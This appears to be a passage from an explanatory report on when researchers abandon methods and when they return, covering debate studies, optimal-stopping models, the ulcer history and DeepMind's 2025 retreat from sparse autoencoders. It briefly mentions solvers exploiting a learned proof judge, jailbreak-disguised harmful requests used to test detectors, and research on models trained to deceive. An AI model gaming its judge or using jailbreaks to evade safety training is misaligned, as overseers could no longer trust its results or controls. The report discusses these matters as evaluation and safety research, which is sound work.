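| Debate between people, 2020 | Over a year of changing the rules | Judges can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify | A new game with a theoretical guarantee | 5, in theory only | Long arguments that a single flaw can overturn |
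| Short written debates, 2022 | Two studies | "Not a helpful format" for reading comprehension | Hidden story, longer exchanges, skilled debaters, another baseline | 1 | Short arguments did not help judges who had the story |
| Self-correction, 2023 | Four models, several prompts | Models cannot correct their reasoning "yet" | Training on problems with known answers | 1 | Prompting alone does not reliably help |
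| Step-level rewards, 2025 | Unpublished | Unsuccessful, though others might succeed | A learned judge of whole proofs, with a second model checking it | Under 1, in part | Solvers learn to exploit a learned judge |
| Sparse autoencoders, 2025 | Several teams, several tasks | A lower priority, but not useless | Better choice of features for steering | No full revival | Simpler baselines still do better |

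The three gaps of 17 years are a coincidence, and other choices of date would change them.

The guess about multilayer networks and the belief about backgammon were clearly premature. Both were general claims, and later results contradicted them as worded. The sentence in the 2022 debate abstract is nearly as clear a case, because a different kind of debate helped with the same questions a year later. The other verdicts were narrower, and later results have undermined them less.

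The obstacles also differed. Translation in 1997 needed computers that did not yet exist, so waiting for bigger machines would have been the right advice. That advice would have been mostly wrong for neural networks in 1969, because multilayer networks needed a training rule, which a 1970 computer could have demonstrated on a small problem. Debate at first lacked models that could argue at all, and the studies of short written debates and of steering tested only one or two versions of a method.

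The verdicts that followed the most thorough published work, on debate between people and on self-correction, were also carefully worded, and they have held up fairly well. But eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and the recent verdicts have had at most six years to be proved wrong.

### Most abandoned methods stay abandoned

The strongest objection to learning from these cases is that people remember them because the methods came back. Few people write the history of a technique that failed in 1975 and would still fail today. Weak hardware held back several of the revived methods, but it presumably also held back many methods that would never have worked.

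Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers drop 1,000 methods in a decade, 600 of them after tests on inadequate computers. Twenty of the 1,000 later succeed, including 15 of those 600. Someone who studies only the successes will find that three-quarters of them had needed better computers. But only 2.5 per cent of the 600 ever worked. Although that is twice the rate for the other 400, having been tested on inadequate computers is still a poor reason to keep working on any particular method.

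Continuing to work on a method also takes time away from other research. After Widrow's group gave up on training hidden layers, its members did useful work on adaptive filters and antennas. Another twenty years on their old learning rules would probably have produced much less.

Evidence on how often abandoned work returns is indirect. Lu, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics*, followed 1,279 terms that librarians added to the index of medical research between 2001 and 2010. They counted a topic as popular once it had 25 articles in a year, and as faded if it then stayed below 25 for two years in a row. Of the 484 topics that became popular, 169 faded, and 68 of those had reached 25 articles in a year again by the end of 2019.

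The 40 per cent return rate may overstate how often abandoned ideas recover, because a topic that hovers around 25 articles a year can "fade" and "return" without much changing. The rate also measures popularity, not whether an idea worked. Another 795 terms never became popular, and a method that two groups try and then drop, like neural translation in 1997, has more in common with those.

The figure for software is lower. In *Beyond the Grave*, Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) studied 12,570 scientific software projects that a common rule classed as abandoned because nobody had changed the code for six months. Programmers later changed the code of 2,984 of them, or 24 per cent. In a sample of 750 of these, 28 per cent recovered and stayed active, 32 per cent recovered and then declined again, and 11.5 per cent had only automated changes or a single burst of activity. If the sample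 were typical, about 7 per cent of the "abandoned" projects would have made a lasting return, but it over-represents well-known projects, so the true figure may be lower. Six months is also a short gap, and a researcher who writes code between grants may not have abandoned the project.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how long 22 million papers went unnoticed before other researchers began to cite them heavily. They found no clear line between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties", which are recognised only after a long delay. One paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, published in 1901, went unnoticed for over a century. But citations to most papers peak once, early on, and nearly 90 per cent of papers had already fallen sharply from their peak. *Forsaking your own* (2025) cites an analysis of about half a million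 papers from 1980, which found that nearly all significant work is well cited within three to five years. According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), the chance that a deeply neglected paper will eventually be recognised falls rapidly the longer it has gone unnoticed.

None of these studies counts methods that failed a test and later passed it, but together they suggest that a lasting return is uncommon. They may understate how many abandoned ideas are good, because an idea can return only if someone tries it again. *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (2017) reports that scientists tend not to go back to subjects they have left, so the people who know a method best are often not the ones who test it on better equipment.

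### How long to keep trying

Economists have worked out when stopping is rational in a simple version of this problem. A researcher can do established work, which yields a steady value of w per year, or try a new method without knowing whether it is good or bad. A bad method yields nothing. A good one produces breakthroughs at random times, averaging λ per year, and yields an average value of g per year, which is more than w.

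Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analyse this choice for one or more players. ("Bandit" comes from the slang for slot machines, and their own examples are drug trials and oil exploration.) Let p be the researcher's probability that the method is good. While she works on it without success, p falls at the rate

λp(1 − p)

The first breakthrough raises p to 1, since a bad method never produces one. If none comes, she should continue until p reaches a cut-off and then stop for good. For a single researcher the cut-off is

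p* = μw / [(μ + 1)(g − w) + μw], where μ = r/λ

and r is the rate at which she discounts future rewards.

Suppose established work yields 1, a good method yields 5, a good method brings a breakthrough every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and r is 10 per cent a year. Then μ is 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.2/5, or 4 per cent. If she starts with 30 per cent confidence that the method is good and has no success, her confidence falls to 21 per cent after one year, 14 per cent after two and 9 per cent after three. It reaches 4 per cent after about four years and eight months, when she should stop. Someone who compared only the immediate returns would stop at w/g, or 20 per cent, after just 13 months. Continuing for longer is worthwhile because a breakthrough would bring benefits for years afterwards.

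Keller and colleagues point out that a researcher who follows the optimal stopping rule will still sometimes abandon a good method. In this example, a good method has about a 10 per cent chance of producing nothing before she stops. If she had started with only 10 per cent confidence in the method, she would have stopped after two years, and a good method would have had a 37.5 per cent chance of producing nothing by then. Such mistakes become less frequent when the alternative work is less valuable, when researchers are more patient, and when more of them cooperate. A later revival is therefore weak evidence that the people who stopped had behaved unreasonably.

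If five groups share their results and maximise their joint reward, the best cut-off in the example drops from the single researcher's 4 per cent to about 1 per cent, and together they put in 7.6 group-years before giving up. But if each group maximises only its own reward, it prefers to let the others explore and to learn from their results. In the equilibrium where all the groups behave alike, they stop at 4 per cent, however many groups there are. Five groups then explore no more in total than one would alone, which is a reason to expect whole fields to give up too early.

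### Failure with inadequate tools

In this model a good method can always produce a breakthrough. But the translation networks of 1997 could have been a good idea and still had no chance of a breakthrough on the computers of the time. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) studies two players with different technologies for exploring. The simpler extension below is original to this report.

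Let a be the probability that the available tools are adequate, and assume that with inadequate tools even a good method produces nothing. The probability that a good method would have yielded no breakthrough after T years of work is then

F = a × e^(−λT) + (1 − a)

and a starting belief p₀ becomes

p₀F / (p₀F + 1 − p₀)

This is the updating formula for negative results, with the detection probability written as a(1 − e^(−λT)).

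| Chance that the tools are adequate | Belief after 4.7 years without success, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 0% | 30% |

If the tools were almost certainly inadequate, nearly five years of failure should hardly change anyone's mind, and neither should more years of the same work. If a, the chance that the tools were adequate, is 20 per cent, belief in the method can never fall below about 25.5 per cent, however long the failures continue.

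Stopping can still be right. The chance that the method is good and also works with present tools is only 0.2 × 30 per cent, or 6 per cent, and she should compare this figure with the cut-off. After about ten months it falls to 4 per cent, and she should do something else, even though she still thinks the method is 29 per cent likely to be good. (This ignores the value of being able to return later, which would make stopping more attractive.) If better tools arrive, she should start again at once, since 29 per cent is far above the cut-off.

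Anyone reluctant to give up a belief can use the extension to protect it from every experiment by setting *a* close to zero. The value of *a* therefore needs its own evidence, such as a test of whether the same equipment detects a known effect. For translation, arithmetic is enough evidence, because a single training run of the 2014 network would have taken a 1997 workstation several centuries.

### When a whole field stops at once

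From 1875, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, while others blamed excess acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, and concluded that the bacteria seen earlier were contaminants. Researchers then concentrated on acid for at least two decades.

Palmer had coloured his samples with a Gram stain, which shows the relevant bacterium poorly. A silver stain shows it well, but doctors then used silver mainly for nerve tissue. Robin Warren used it, saw the bacteria in 1979, and shared the 2005 Nobel Prize with Barry Marshall for showing that *Helicobacter pylori* is the main cause of ulcers. Because all thousand biopsies depended on one stain, the later hundreds added little to the first few.

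The philosopher Kevin Zollman took this episode as an example of a community dropping a good idea although each scientist behaved sensibly. His computer model works as follows:

1. Scientists choose between two methods. One succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent, but nobody knows this.
2. Each scientist starts with a random opinion of each method.
3. In every round, each applies the method she currently thinks better 1,000 times. She then updates her opinions using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
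4. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checks whether everyone has settled on the better method.

Communities in which each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours succeeded more often than communities in which everyone saw everything. When all results are public, a run of bad luck for the better method can lead everyone to drop it at once. Nobody then gathers more data about it, so the mistake isn't corrected. With fewer connections, somebody usually keeps using the method long enough to find out that it is better.

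Stubbornness has a similar effect. When Zollman gave his scientists very firm initial opinions, the fully connected community became the most reliable. Combining stubbornness with poor communication was worse than either alone, because some scientists still disagreed at the end. He concluded that a community needs diversity only for a while.

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, showed that the benefit of fewer connections disappears under other settings of the model. They call reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities. The settings may matter because they affect how easily chance can mislead researchers. In Zollman's example, chance alone typically moves the result of 1,000 trials by about 1.6 percentage points, sixteen times the difference between the two methods, so which method looks better after a round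 or two is almost random. If the methods differed by ten points, one round of each would nearly always identify the better one, and there would be few misleading results for secrecy to protect against.

The ulcer case is a doubtful argument for sharing less. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Wider communication would have helped the better hypothesis. Historians have re-examined whether Palmer's paper was the main reason researchers turned away from bacteria. If interest in bacteria had already faded, the paper's role would resemble that of *Perceptrons*, which appeared after most of the researchers had left.

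Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare several other ways to keep a minority approach alive and warn that these can do harm by delaying agreement on a method that works. One of their more promising suggestions is for funding bodies to coordinate who works on what. This would also address the free-riding in the economic model, where every group waits for the others to explore.

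### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team had to make this kind of decision about sparse autoencoders, the networks that break a language model's internal activity into "features". The activity at a given point in the text is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one entry per feature, and then tries to rebuild x by adding up fixed patterns, one for each active feature. Training reduces

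(size of the error in rebuilding x)² + c × (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first term keeps the information and the second forces the autoencoder to use few features at a time. In one of the team's experiments, the autoencoder had about 131,000 features. Training requires no labels.

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling up and studying these autoencoders as its two main goals, so it was judging a method in which it had invested heavily. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders would be valuable for ambitious purposes, they should already do something useful that simpler methods could not.

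The test on harmful requests used 4,046 training examples, some disguised with "jailbreaks", wordings meant to get round a model's safety training. Another 3,850 examples, from different sources and with other disguises, were used to test whether a detector worked on requests unlike those in its training set. Some harmless requests contained harmful text, such as an instruction to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

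The baseline, a linear probe applied directly to x, scored over 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. Detectors using a single feature could not fit the training data. Those using about 20 features fitted it but did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. The team had expected a few meaningful features to generalise better than a probe that could pick up accidental patterns.

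A probe trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt version of x also did worse on unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information. But autoencoders also helped the probe. One feature responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training requests contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this clue, which the probe might otherwise have relied on. They acknowledge that this tilted the comparison slightly against autoencoders, though they think they would have found the problem by other means.

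The decision also rested on Kantamneni and colleagues' tests of classifiers and on other groups' work on steering and on making models forget information. Smith and colleagues wrote that autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field soon and "plausibly never will", and they thought researchers had over-invested in them. They said they could return to the method if they found an important and tractable research question for it, or if there was real progress on its main faults. In the meantime they moved to other projects, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

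One commenter on the post argued that the test favoured the probe, which learns from labelled examples of exactly the concept the experimenters want. An autoencoder might find the model's own, slightly different concept of harm, which would fit the labels less well but could still predict the model's behaviour better. The commenter proposed testing whether features predict if a model will refuse a request. This is a good objection to concluding that the features are meaningless, but a weaker one to the team's actual conclusion, since someone who wants to detect harmful requests would still choose the probe.

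Sam Marks, who had used autoencoder features to remove a bias from a classifier, thought that researchers who had expected autoencoders to give a complete and accurate account of a model's computation had good reason to be disappointed. He himself had always treated them as a rough tool for grouping a model's activity, and thought they were most promising where no labelled data can isolate the unwanted behaviour. He conceded that a simple alternative had since done well on his own test case, which made him less confident that his approach would work on harder ones.

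His concession matches the experience of Kantamneni and colleagues, who write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They also noted that few negative results about the method preceded theirs, and that the positive studies each examined one example, with baselines of uneven quality. Early optimism about autoencoders was therefore probably somewhat too high.

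By 2026 researchers were still using sparse autoencoders, but the method had not recovered. Steering had improved but still did not beat prompting, and researchers had raised doubts about how the method's successes were measured. Researchers have also applied it to new kinds of network, including one trained by Q-learning, the algorithm behind the Atari player. In that study, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026), the autoencoder found features that people could interpret, along with many that never became active.

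The team's decision looks justified on this evidence. The probe found information about harmful intent in the same activity that the autoencoder received, so the team's tools were adequate in that important respect. Palmer's stain would have failed this check. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about current autoencoders as detectors than a failed experiment in 1997 was about neural translation. It is weaker evidence about better designs, and Smith and colleagues mention a recent variant that had reduced two known faults. Other groups kept working on the method, which avoided the risk in Zollman's model that everyone stops and no more evidence arrives. The decision would look premature if a later autoencoder beat well-tuned probes or prompts on the tasks where the 2025 versions lost. Even then, the published wording would need little correction, because the team did not claim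 that the method was useless or that its faults were permanent.
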